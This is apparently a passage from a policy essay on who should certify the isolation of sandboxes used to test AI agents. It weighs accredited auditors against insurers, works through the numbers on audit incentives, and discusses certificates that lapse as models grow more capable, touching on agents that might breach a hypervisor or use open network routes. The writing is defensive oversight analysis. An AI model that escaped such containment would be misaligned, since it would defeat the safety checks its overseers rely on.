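Many security firms already do the kind of work needed to check an isolation boundary, and few depend on AI developers for most of their income. If an accreditation body removes careless firms from its list, accredited firms can provide many competent checks, and no single firm has to be beyond suspicion.

The tester chooses and pays the auditor, so a lenient auditor may attract more customers. The payment card industry, for example, uses automated scanners to check whether companies meet its security standard. Mitch and colleagues cite independent tests in which some scanners failed to detect known flaws consistently, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

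An accreditation body can test auditors by building a sandbox with, say, 20 hidden gaps and counting how many each auditor finds. An auditor that finds 18 has shown a detection rate of about 90% for gaps of that kind, and one that finds five should lose its approval. The body can also assign auditors to testers instead of letting testers choose. With both measures, private auditors have the best claim to inspect the boundary. They would still depend on evaluators to describe what the agent can do and on a public authority to set the standard.

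#### The insurer

An insurer that covers damage from AI tests loses money if a boundary fails, so it has a reason to check that the boundary works. It can also make an inspection a condition of cover without a law requiring one. Insurers have long paid for safety checks. American fire insurers, for example, supported the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical equipment since the 1890s. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, already combines standards and audits with insurance for AI agents.

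An insurer's interest ends at the limit of its policy, however. Suppose a failed boundary would cause $100 million of damage, the policy pays at most $10 million, and an audit would reduce the probability of failure from 3% to 1%. The insurer saves an average of

0.02 × $10 million = $200,000,

while society as a whole saves

0.02 × $100 million = $2 million.

The insurer would not pay for a $300,000 audit, even though the audit would be worth more than that to society. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and they have very few incidents of this kind to work from. A law could require testers to carry much higher cover, which would bring the audit's value to the insurer closer to its value to society. Even then, an insurer would be better suited to imposing a consequence for failure than to certifying isolation, because it can rely on an accredited auditor's report instead of inspecting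 the sandbox itself.

### When the model improves before the certificate expires

Any of these certifiers could make matters worse if people trusted its certificates too much. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, he warned in a message quoted by KQED that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The same worry applies to certificates. In 2026, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5.1 by September. If a developer starts testing a new model every three months and a certificate lasts a year, it will start testing three of the four models after the assessor has left.

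If a certificate covers only agents as capable as last spring's, it could remain true as agents improve, but readers might overlook that condition. Testers might also monitor less because they have a certificate, which could make the certified environment less safe than an uncertified one whose operators are still worried.

One answer is to let certificates lapse after certain events as well as on a set date. A certificate could lapse when a model exceeds a stated score on a test of cyber ability, or when somebody publishes a serious flaw in a trusted component. The test-score condition is hard to apply, because a developer may learn what a new model can do only by running it in the sandbox. The developer would have to run the first tests offline, under the strictest certified conditions, and relax those conditions only once it had the scores.

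It would be better to certify a sandbox's network configuration separately from its hypervisor's ability to withstand the agent. A certificate that the sandbox has no open route to the internet stays valid for any model until somebody changes the configuration. A certificate for the hypervisor should name the models it covers, because whether the hypervisor would hold depends on the model. AIUC-1's quarterly updates show that a standard can change quickly, but a sandbox isn't checked against the new version until an assessor returns.

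The objection is therefore strongest against a single mark that declares an environment "isolated", and much weaker against a dated statement that no listed connection was open. No competent inspector could have issued such a statement for Irregular's machines, however quickly models were improving.
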